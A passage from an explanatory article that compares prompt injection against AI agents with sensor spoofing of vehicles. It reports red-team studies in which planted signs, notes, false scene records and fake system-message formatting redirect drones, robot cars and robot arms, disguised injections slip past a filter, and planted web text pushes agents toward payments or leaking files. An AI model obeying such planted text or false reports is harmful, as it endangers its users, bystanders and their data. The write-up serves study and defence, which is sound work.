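Fable 5.1 did best of the three against the collected attacks, yet Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. A model's resistance to known attacks evidently doesn't predict well how it will resist an attacker who has practiced on the task. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. The test conditions favored Shade, however, because a real attacker seldom knows the exact task in advance and risks detection with every attempt.

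Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same company, resisted attacks better than any of these. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against it and broke seven scenarios. In the competition, by contrast, the more capable Claude models had resisted better.

The 0.1% rate for Fable 5.1 is imprecise because it rests on only five successes in 7,124 runs. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered instead. This did not noticeably change the success rate, and users of the product would get the same substitution.

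The collection of attacks also changes over time, so a success rate describes a model against the attacks in use when it was tested. When Opus 5 came out in July, the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for the same model was 4.8% in the September report, after Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its reported results.

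The defenses a product adds around a model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat reported, from Anthropic's figures of May 2026, that the company's browser agent with Opus 4.8 obeyed planted text in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But those attacks came from testing an older model, and Anthropic noted in September that they still worked on newer models when the safeguards were off.

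Comparisons between companies are less reliable. In Anthropic's September report, the most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services, and gave a robustness score instead of a success rate. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests, meaning the tests could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI had therefore trained a model to invent new attacks.

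Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to be in a similar position. The security company PromptArmor advertises its test, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one in which any attack on that model succeeded. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result, but even its claim implies that no attack succeeded in the other tests it knew of.

Resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily with each release. Researchers found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked prompt injections less effectively than earlier versions, in an analysis published by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. They criticized Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

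### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but attackers can try often. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5%, this comes to 39% after 100 attempts, 63% after 200 and more than 99% after 1,000. Lowering *p* to 0.1% means the attacker needs more attempts, but the chance of success is still 63% after 1,000. The chance reaches one half after about 0.7/*p* attempts, which is 140 attempts at 0.5% and 700 at 0.1%. Only content that contains an attack counts as an attempt, so reading a thousand harmless emails a day does not add to this risk.

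The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but measured success rates rise more slowly than it predicts. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, from which the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen. VentureBeat gives its rate as 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200, a level the formula predicts by the eighth attempt.

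Some situations are more vulnerable than others, which accounts for much of the gap. Suppose an attack always fails in half of all situations and succeeds 10% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, but no number of attempts will raise the chance of success in a randomly chosen situation above 50%. Shade's results against Fable 5.1 are consistent with this. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts on each scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine were never broken.

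Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so learning did not speed up attackers much overall. For several models, though, successes began to rise more steeply at some point, possibly because participants had found an effective method and reused it.

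Outcomes are also not independent when one attacker sends the same email to many people whose agents all run the same model with the same settings, because those agents tend to fail together. If 1,000 agents read an email that works 0.5% of the time on average, the expected number of hijacked agents is five, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But when agents fail together, most such emails may hijack no agents and a few may hijack hundreds. The average rate doesn't show this risk, which matters more to the operator of a popular agent than to any single user.

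### Injections outside the laboratory

None of these tests measures how often people plant such text in practice or what damage it does. Planted text on a website is evidence that somebody attempted an attack. To establish damage, an investigator also has to show that an agent read the text and acted on it, and that the action harmed someone.

Researchers have demonstrated the middle steps on commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues cite several demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2024 he used injected text to extract personal information through Microsoft Copilot and to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and in 2025 he demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT's browsing agent and on the coding agent Devin. These cases show that products in everyday use were vulnerable, but not that criminals had exploited the same weaknesses.

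Real victims would be hard to count because a successful attack of the kind the competition rewarded leaves the user with a plausible answer, and the evidence is in a private log that nobody has a reason to open. Ships' position broadcasts revealed GPS spoofing at sea, but agents publish no comparable record of what they read and did.

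## Robots run by language models, where both attacks apply

Some robots now use a language model to decide what to do next, which exposes them to both prompt injection and sensor spoofing. Words on a sign in front of the camera can act as an injected instruction, and a false distance reading can reach the model as a sentence in its context. Either attack results in a physical movement.

### From camera image to command

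Conventional driving software sorts what a camera records into fixed categories such as car, pedestrian or stop sign, so a written sentence that fits none of them has no effect. A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, can read the sentence. Developers want this ability because it helps a robot cope with situations nobody programmed it to handle, such as choosing a roof for an emergency landing.

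Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model's computation as follows, with the symbols changed here:

*y* = *L*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*))

*V* converts the image *I* into vectors, and *T* does the same with the developer's text prompt *p*. The language model *L* processes both sets of vectors together and returns text *y*, such as "stop", which other software turns into motor commands. Because the image and prompt vectors lie in the same space, a photographed word can have much the same effect as a typed one.

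The robot that Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) built for *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* sends both sensor data and instructions to one model, GPT-4o. At every step, the model receives a camera image, a map drawn from LiDAR distances, the operator's instruction and the results of the previous step, and returns a command to move, turn or stop. Vision-language-action models leave out the intermediate text. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) defines them as models that predict the next few actions directly from camera images, a language instruction and the state of the robot's own body.

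The markers that separate a tool's output from the user's message help even less with images. A marker can show where an image starts, but not which part of it is a message from a stranger. The robot also can't ignore the whole image, because the same image shows the obstacles it has to avoid.

Text can also distort the measurement itself by making the model mistake one object for another. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading words in images lowered the average accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percentage points.

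### Signs that redirect vehicles

Burbano and colleagues tested whether signs could change a robot's decisions, using an attack called CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". The attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software and can only put a sign where the camera will see it, but knows the developer's prompt and can try out signs on the same model beforehand.

The first test system was a drone that had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. The second was DriveLM, a driving agent that answers questions about photographs from six car cameras. The third was CloudTrack, which lets a drone search for a car that matches a description, in this case a particular police department's patrol car. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the team had not used to prepare the signs.

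| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL, a small open model, often gave the attacker's answer even when there was no sign, so the signs caused only some of its errors. GPT-4o almost never gave that answer without a sign. Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it reads text better.

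The fourth system was a real vehicle, a small robotic car that UC Santa Cruz says drove through the halls of an engineering building. A second robotic car blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The team put a printed sign on or beside the second car and took photographs under different lighting. They measured how often the model wrongly commanded the car to proceed, not how often it collided. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from about 4% to 88% with the sign on the second car and to 93% with the sign beside it. With InternVL, it rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively.

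Burbano and colleagues also simulated the full landing task with two roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. A sign on the debris-strewn roof stating that it was safe diverted the drone there in 92% of runs.

GPT-4o's explanation of one wrong decision by the robotic car described the vehicle ahead and the sign, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told the car to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Such an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but it shows that the model's output can include the relevant danger and still recommend the dangerous action. A defense that only makes the model describe hazards before acting would not have helped in this case.

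In its explanation, the model also treated the sign's instruction to proceed as evidence that the way was clear. Drivers make a similar inference when they see a road worker's sign to proceed and assume that someone has checked the lane. The model's mistake was to trust a sign of unknown origin over the obstacle in the same image.

The four tests used two kinds of attack. The landing sign and the words on the wrong car contained false claims, the first about a roof and the second about who owned the car. The signs for DriveLM and the robotic car contained orders. Some written orders from strangers are legitimate on a road, and Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication fails on public streets because nobody can list in advance who may give such orders.

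A conventional adversarial patch, which is a computed pattern without readable words, had much less effect than signs did. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The team ran this test on a different model, LLaVA, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for signs, but they fit the view that signs work through their meaning.

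### Results on newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and InternVL2.5 came out that December. Both are now old, and newer tests have had mixed results.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm had to sort fruit and vegetables into colored baskets. They photographed the scenes and asked three models for a plan, in 5,670 trials. The notes achieved the attacker's goal in 27.0% of attempts on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A note with a harmless greeting never achieved it, so the effect came from the notes' content, not the mere presence of text.

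The models' written reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. This allowed Samarakoon and colleagues to split the success rate into two factors:

P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(success | mention)

| Model | Reasoning mentions the note | Attack succeeds when mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

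GPT-4o mentioned the note less often than Gemini but usually followed the note when it did mention it. Qwen did better on both measures. Since a robot may need to read labels, a low rate in the middle column is the better protection.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded, while those that claimed the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the task. Notes that offered a different sorting rule never succeeded when the task named only a destination, but succeeded in up to 38% of trials when the task stated the original sorting rule.

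Covering all text in the image before the model received it reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all three models. The arm could still sort fruit, but a robot that has to find a warehouse shelf or identify a medicine would lose the labels it needs.

Larger or newer models are not reliably safer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, tested 12 models on images with planted text and found that larger ones were generally more susceptible. Gemini 3 and the largest Qwen3-VL model were among the most susceptible, although a smaller Qwen3-VL model had resisted best in the sorting task. The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a good result for one model is weak evidence about others in the same family.

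Outside robotics, *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that existing image-based attacks were much less effective at getting harmful actions from the frontier models it tested. The paper's own attack still succeeded, and text planted in images sometimes helped a text injection succeed when it had failed alone. All these results predate the flagship models of November 2026, so CHAI's success rates may not hold for current models.

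### Why a filter for instructions misses false reports

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested planted instructions and false sensor data on the same kind of simulated robot. In the first test, the robot's software read the text on an object and passed it to a language model, which chose where to drive. The correct destination was zone A, and the attacker wanted the robot to go to zone B. Dorzhiev tried three forms of planted instruction on five models, running each form 100 times on each model.

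Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Gemma 3n obeyed all three forms every time. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B always resisted a plain demand to ignore earlier instructions, but always obeyed the two forms that imitated the formatting of a system message or a prompt template. DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed the three forms in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. The average across all models and forms was 83.5%. Four of the five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none had the extra safeguards of a commercial product.

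Dorzhiev then put a filter in front of the model. Its first stage searched for suspicious words and formats and blocked any message that named both zones. A second language model judged the remaining suspicious messages. The filter stopped every known attack and let through all 20 harmless commands in a small check.

The defense let 10.2% of attacks succeed across 19 disguised versions, with 30 trials each. Two of the disguises accounted for all 58 successes, working in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials, so an attacker who found either one would have succeeded almost every time. The second stage did not stop these attacks, because the first had already classified both messages as clean.

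In another part of the study, the attacker falsified the robot's LiDAR data. The robot's software grouped 360 distance readings into eight directions, described in words whether each was clear, and put this description into the model's instructions. Fake readings of nearby obstacles made the robot turn or stop as the attacker intended in all 90 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model tested this way.

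The attacker sent the readings through the robot's middleware (the software that carries messages between its components), which had authentication switched off, rather than using a laser. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with this access could also have sent commands straight to the motors. False readings are harder to notice afterwards than direct commands, because in the logs the robot appears to react sensibly to obstacles.

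A filter that looks for instructions can't tell a false obstacle warning from a true one if it examines only the message. The text "obstacle 30 centimeters ahead" is the same whether or not the obstacle exists, so the filter has to block both the true and false warnings or pass both. Telling them apart takes information from outside the message, such as a reading from a second sensor.

Dorzhiev's experiment illustrates this argument but doesn't test it, because the filter never inspected the LiDAR channel. Dorzhiev says the 100% success rate was expected, since the model fully trusted the sensor description and nothing checked it. A conventional controller would probably have stopped for the same readings. In the first test, the filter blocked some false reports, such as a claim that a package had been moved from one zone to the other, but it did so because they named both zones. It would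 have blocked a true report in the same words.

In the sorting experiment, Samarakoon and colleagues added a warning to the prompt to ignore any written instructions in the scene, which cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 27.0% to 6.7%. But under the most detailed version of the task, two notes still worked every time. One was a plain prohibition, which the warning should have covered. The other falsely reported that the correct basket was out of service, so it contained no instruction for the model to ignore.

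In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale and with newer models. Their simulated robots planned from a written record of the scene, which listed objects, locations and the results of earlier actions. The attacker had a fixed goal, such as making the robot pick up a tomato instead of bread. In one condition the attacker added a command to the record, and in another the attacker changed entries to false but plausible ones. The table gives the results for a simulated household.

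| Model | Command changed the plan | False record changed the plan | Command achieved the goal | False record achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88% | 100% | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 48% | 7% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6% | 100% | 5% | 50% |

GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus almost always resisted the command, but Qwen accepted the false record every time. Resisting planted instructions evidently doesn't make a model resist false reports. The difference between the two attacks was smaller in two other simulated environments, where commands changed the plan in 29% to 87% of cases and false records changed it in 91% to 100%.

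Changed plans often failed in practice because the robot couldn't reach an object or carry out a step. Contradictions among the false entries also weakened the attack, reducing the share of changed plans in one test from 100% to 37.5%.

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could alter the robot's internal record and did not test how an attacker would do so. They also ran a demonstration on a real humanoid robot, which left its route and walked toward a computer. The team had typed the scene description by hand, so the demonstration shows that a false record can redirect a real robot, but not that spoofing the camera would have produced that record.

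### Robots that share a model

A single language model can also control several robots. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi studied such a system in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026). Each request to the model contains every robot's observations, and the reply contains an action for each robot. In a simulated kitchen, two robots called Alice and Bob had to put food in the fridge. To make them break a mug and an egg, the attacker planted a false contamination notice in one robot's observations. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and each attack condition had only five runs.

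When the notice appeared in Alice's observations, Bob took part in the breaking in all five runs, although it did not appear in his. Bob did most of it, averaging 2.0 harmful actions per run to Alice's 0.6. An investigator who looked only at the robots' behavior would suspect the wrong robot, as in the simulated drone swarm. In 13 of the 30 attacked runs with several robots, the team completed both its own task and the attacker's.

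When the notice appeared only in Bob's observations, Alice never joined in. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the model writing Alice's action before it reaches Bob's part of the prompt. But a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything, so this can't be the full explanation. The model may tend to give the extra work to the robot listed later. When both robots received the notice, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4.

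The team then gave each robot its own request to the model, containing only its own observations. With the notice planted on Alice, Bob participated in none of the runs, compared with 60% under the shared arrangement. An earlier test of that same shared condition had produced 100%, so results from five runs can vary this much. If separation made no difference, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group by chance about one time in twelve. Including the earlier five runs lowers that probability to below 1%, so the benefit is probably real.

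Even with separation, Alice still obeyed the notice in her own observations. The team completed 50% of the attacker's two actions, down from 90%. The robots also still shared a memory of what they had found, and a notice that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food entered this memory in all five runs. In four of them, Bob's written reasoning began to mention the supposed contamination, and in one he broke the egg after finishing his own task.

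For most of those runs, Bob did the right things for a false reason, so a monitor that checked only his actions would have found nothing wrong. Giving each robot its own memory would block this route of attack, but the robots would lose a way to tell each other where the food is.

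## How the two attackers differ in access, cost and aims

Both a sensor spoofer and someone who plants text can compromise a robot run by a language model, but they need different resources. Security engineers use a threat model to describe what an attacker knows, wants and can access. A defense that relies on the attacker lacking something, such as a transmitter within range, won't stop an attacker who doesn't need it.

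Hatami and colleagues rate the skill and access an attacker needs as low for indirect prompt injection and medium for sensor attacks, and they consider injection more likely. They rate the impact of sensor attacks higher, "critical" against "high", because these attacks can injure people. Sensor attacks also cost more to defend against, and both kinds of attack are hard to detect. These ratings are judgments from the literature on agents that control machinery, not counts of incidents.

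| | Spoofing a sensor | Planting text | What changes for an agent's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equipment within range | Any place where strangers can write | Guarding the surroundings doesn't help, but restricting sources does |
| Scale | Precise control of one vehicle or crude displacement of many | The same order to every agent that reads it | Comparing reports across users is worth more |
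| Rehearsal | Similar hardware, different conditions | Often the identical model | Passing a fixed test proves less |
| Timing | Attacker adjusts the signal live | Text waits and can't adapt | Slow checks become affordable |
| Duration | True signals return afterwards | Text stays in context or memory | Keeping outside text out of memory helps |
| Aim | Diversion, crash, disruption | Payments, data theft, other unauthorized actions | Outgoing data needs its own controls |

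### Reach and scale

A spoofer has to get a signal to the sensor. The White Sands team needed a transmitter on a nearby hilltop, and the LiDAR attack on a moving car needed a device beside the road. Shielding or a directional antenna can weaken such a signal, and transmitting can reveal the attacker's position.

On November 9, 2026, about 80 aircraft lost GPS over the southern North Sea within 19 minutes. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* used lines of sight to place the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. The RNT Foundation's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) mapped the likely position of a Russian ship. These aircraft lost their signal rather than receiving a false one, but a spoofer also has to transmit, and investigators can look for its transmitter in much the same way.

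An attacker who plants text needs no equipment near the victim and can be long gone when an agent reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found injected prompts on thousands of web pages and hosts. Most came from a small set of reused templates, so a new attacker can copy an old attack at almost no cost. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

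Restricting what an agent reads is the closest equivalent to keeping a vehicle or drone far from an attacker. A stranger can't easily reach an agent that opens only documents written by its user's colleagues, although a colleague may still paste a stranger's text into a document. The restriction also rules out tasks such as searching the web or answering customers.

It is tempting to contrast one spoofed drone with thousands of hijacked agents, but one transmitter can deceive many receivers. Raymaker and colleagues built their study of ships around this kind of regional spoofing. In the simplest case, a single antenna broadcasts forged signals for one false position *x*′. A receiver at distance *d* from the antenna gets all of them late by the same amount, so it measures

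*r*ᵢ = |*x*′ − *s*ᵢ| + *c*δ + *d*

As before, *s*ᵢ is the position of satellite *i* and *c*δ is the receiver's clock error expressed as a distance. Because *d* is the same for every satellite, the receiver's calculation treats it as part of the clock error. Every receiver in range therefore computes its position as *x*′, wherever it really is, so ships kilometers apart appear to be in the same place.

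A spoofer who sends the same signal to many vehicles can't control each one separately. To steer one ship, the spoofer has to start the false position at that ship's true position, and the same signal will make the positions of nearby ships appear to jump suddenly. Raymaker and colleagues found more than 17,000 episodes of physically implausible movement, lasting 31,000 hours in total.

An attacker who plants text doesn't face this choice. One web page can carry the same instruction to every agent that reads it, and each hijacked agent follows it using its own user's accounts. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons why indirect injection can do more harm than a user's own attack on a model, since one person can plant text on many pages and reach many agents without contacting any of them.

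Repeated attacks give defenders a pattern to look for. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (2026), by Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, describes an onboard monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. Boeing collects these logs from its aircraft in service. A company that runs an agent for many users could similarly compare logs to find text that made several agents behave oddly. This would work best against the common templates, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also found many rare variants, and text written for a single victim would have no match in other users' logs.

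### Rehearsal and transfer between models

A spoofer can practice on a drone of the same type, but distance, weather and the target's movement will differ during the attack. An attacker who plants text can often practice on the same model that the victim's agent runs, because developers sell access to it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 28 assume an attacker who sees only a system's outputs or other visible effects. The practice is still incomplete, because the attacker usually has to guess the user's request.

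An attack developed on one model may also work on another. To measure this, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

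Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a weakness that most models share, while simpler attacks also work on weak models. The exact percentages call for some caution because the sample of forty-four attacks is small and participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model to attack another, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

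These results mean that keeping a model's identity secret gives defenders little protection against attacks developed on a stronger model. They are more encouraging about open models, which attackers can run privately, because attacks developed on weak open models rarely work on the most resistant commercial ones. Attackers who practice on a commercial model send their attempts through its developer's servers, where the developer can look for them.

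### Timing and persistence

To steer a drone, a spoofer has to track its true position and keep adjusting the signal. An attacker who plants text for an AI agent doesn't have to be present when the agent reads it, but also can't correct a wrong guess about what the user will ask.

The defender of an agent often has more time as well. A flight controller has to act on each reading almost at once, whereas an agent that files invoices can hold a message for a minute while other software examines it. Hatami and colleagues note that a protective relay in a power grid works on a four-millisecond cycle, but authenticating a recording by the hum of the electricity supply requires 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The slowest defense that Wang and colleagues tested roughly tripled an agent's running time, which would be intolerable in a relay or an autopilot but may be acceptable in an email assistant.

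Persistence favors the prompt injector over the spoofer. A receiver can be slow to recover after spoofing stops, but the real satellites are still broadcasting, and their signals eventually correct it. Nothing comparable removes planted text from an agent's context.

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on undefended agents in AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated tools. In four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the planted text arrived in the first step, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Attacks that arrived in the first step succeeded more often as tasks got longer, starting from 15.9% in two-step tasks and 40.3% in three-step tasks. Longer tasks may differ in other ways, so persistence may not explain the whole increase.

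Clearing the context removes the injection, but the agent also loses its record of the task. Raghavan and Schneier add that a summary of the conversation can still contain the injection. Wen and colleagues instead have separate worker agents read outside content and return only short results in a fixed format, so the raw text never enters the main agent's memory.

Some agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, so an attack can last beyond a single task. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. The defender has to be able to find and delete a bad note, which is much easier with a record of where each note came from.

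### What the attackers want

A false position mainly changes where a vehicle goes, so a spoofer can divert it, crash it or make an area hard to navigate. Raymaker and colleagues found that the pattern of spoofing at sea fits regional conflicts and economic sanctions. This points to governments and armed forces more than to thieves, although ship broadcasts don't show who sent the false signals. Many of the affected crews are probably bystanders.

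The person who plants text may want money. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In 30 of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, the attacks target integrity, which means they try to make a system do or conclude something wrong. Attacks in four papers aim to steal data, and those in two aim to stop the system from working. These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, and criminals may well rank data theft higher.

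An attacker can make an agent that has access to a mailbox and a way to send messages send them its owner's files, which a spoofed drone doesn't normally do. Nobody can take the data back afterwards. Preventing this requires controlling what leaves the system, which defenses for position sensors never had to do. All 41 defenses in the survey protect integrity, but only 17 also protect confidential data, and none protects against attacks that keep an agent too busy to work.

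An agent can usually stop safely. If an agent sorting invoices suspects an attack and halts, the invoices stay unsorted until someone looks, whereas a drone that suspects an attack in flight still has to come down somewhere.

### Raghavan and Schneier's argument about physics

Raghavan and Schneier give a more basic reason to doubt that vehicle defenses will carry over. They begin by claiming that physical constraints protected the fighter pilots for whom Boyd devised his loop, because radar returns were bound by physics and tampering with an observation required physical access. They write that observations were "authenticated by their presence."

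Text and images have no such protection, because text can claim anything and an image can show something impossible. Planted text is also in the same language as legitimate instructions, so a filter that looks for foreign input may miss it. Checking with a second model doesn't solve the problem, because the second model has the same weakness as the first.

If all of this is right, an agent has no counterpart to checks that compare an observation with what is physically possible. Raghavan and Schneier don't say this explicitly. They call for "semantic integrity", which means verifying what data mean as well as the data themselves, but offer no method for achieving it.

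The claim about physics is too strong for satellite navigation. A forged signal physically exists just as a real one does, and the White Sands team took over a drone without touching it. Raghavan and Schneier themselves mention stealth and jamming as successful ways to fool radar. Physics does make some forgeries easy to recognize, such as a ship that appears to cross land. But a careful attacker can avoid these mistakes, and Hatami and colleagues cite attacks that a standard feedback loop cannot detect even in theory. Physical consistency therefore limits what a spoofer can do unnoticed, but it does not prove that a signal is genuine.

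The claim about text is also too strong, because an agent can check more than a message's words. An attacker can pose as the user's bank in an email, but can't produce a valid signature for the bank's internet domain without the bank's key. If the attacker pretends to be answering a message the user sent last week, the user's own mail server has a record of what the user sent. If the attacker writes on a web page that a payment failed, the bank's log records whether it did. The attacker can't easily forge the signature or these records because someone else controls them.

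Such records can establish where a message came from or whether an event took place, but a stranger who writes from a genuine address passes every check of origin. The records also help only if ordinary software checks the message against them. If they merely enter the context as more text, an attacker can imitate them, as the data injection attacks of Choi and colleagues did.

The objection about checkers likewise applies only to checkers that are language models. A short program that compares an account number with a list of approved payees can't be manipulated by persuasive text, but it can check only what its programmer foresaw.

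A drone's last position and speed allow a fairly narrow prediction of its next position, so each new reading can be tested against the one before. Earlier messages in an inbox don't allow a similar prediction. The next message may come from anyone and be about anything, and a surprising message is often the one the user most needs to see. An agent can settle particular claims by checking records, but it can't use those records to predict the next message.

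In a follow-up essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but a few lines later they say they don't know whether a language model can be immune if trusted commands and untrusted input share one channel. Their arguments support the second, more cautious statement.

### Observations that are supposed to give orders

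The deepest difference between the two attacks lies in what the observations are for. A position receiver reports numbers, and nobody wants it to do anything else. The programmer of an autopilot decides in advance how to respond to every possible position, which can be written as

*a* = *g*(*o*)

Here *o* is the observation, *a* is the action and *g* is the programmer's fixed rule. A spoofer can choose *o* but can't change *g*. When a user tells an agent to set up a program by following its documentation, the document supplies part of *g*, so whoever wrote it influences what the agent does, as the user intended.

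Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI around such context-dependent tasks. They described five kinds of task, each with a matching attack, and tested eight defenses with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. The last column of the table shows how the two strongest defenses, Progent and Melon, performed.

| What the agent has to do | What the attacker does | Result with the strongest defenses |
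|---|---|---|
| Use a tool that the user named | Makes it use another tool | Attack almost never succeeds |
| Follow the instructions in a document | Adds a harmful command to the document | Attack almost never succeeds |
| Copy a detail, such as an account number, into the next step | Substitutes a different detail | Little or no improvement |
| Choose between two actions depending on a fact | Fakes the fact | Little or no improvement |
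| Calculate or compare before acting | Corrupts the calculation | Little or no improvement |

Progent enforces rules about which tools an agent may use. Melon runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, Melon raises an alarm, because those calls must come from the outside content. Both defenses can detect an action the user didn't ask for, but not a wrong account number in a payment the user did ask for.

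The split largely follows the distinction between planted instructions and false reports, but not perfectly, because an attacker can also use an instruction to corrupt a calculation, for example by swapping the highest and lowest values. The good results in the first two rows also came with poor task completion. Progent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even without an attack, so it may have stopped some harmful commands in documents simply by not following documents. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may handle both the tasks and the attacks better.

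Wang and colleagues also reviewed the designs of the 41 published defenses and judged that 34 of them can't support context-dependent tasks. Many of these defenses treat the user's words as the only legitimate source of instructions. A position receiver loses no function under the equivalent rule of ignoring commands, because its software accepts only coordinates.

For these tasks, a defense has to work out how much authority the user meant to pass on. Someone who asks an agent to follow an installation guide presumably agrees to installing the packages it lists but not to sending passwords to the guide's author, even if the guide includes both steps. Both come from the same document, and the user's request mentions neither, so checking the document's origin won't separate them. Ten of the 41 defenses rely on a person to write rules in advance or approve particular steps. Wang and colleagues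 leave open how much of this work users are willing and able to do.

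## Detecting observations that do not fit expectations

An autopilot can use physics to predict its next position within a fairly narrow range, so it can reject readings that fall far from the prediction. Language agents also have defenses that detect unexpected observations, but the expectations have to come from something other than physics.

### How a vehicle tests a reading

Many vehicles make the prediction with a Kalman filter, the type of algorithm that the Hornet Mini used at White Sands. The filter keeps an estimate of the vehicle's position and velocity, along with a variance for the estimate's uncertainty. In each cycle, it uses the inertial sensors to calculate where the vehicle should be now, then compares this prediction with a measurement, such as a GPS position. The difference is called the residual, or the "innovation" in *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*,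 a guide to the open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement. How far it moves depends on how uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement.

For a single coordinate, the calculation is

*r* = *z* − *x*

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new estimate = *x* + *K* *r*

Here *x* is the predicted position and *P* its variance, *z* is the measured position and *R* its variance, and *r* is the residual. *K* is the fraction of the residual that the filter uses to correct the prediction.

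Before this correction, many filters test whether the measurement is believable. If nobody has interfered and the two errors are independent, the residual has a variance of *P* + *R*, and the score

*r*² / (*P* + *R*)

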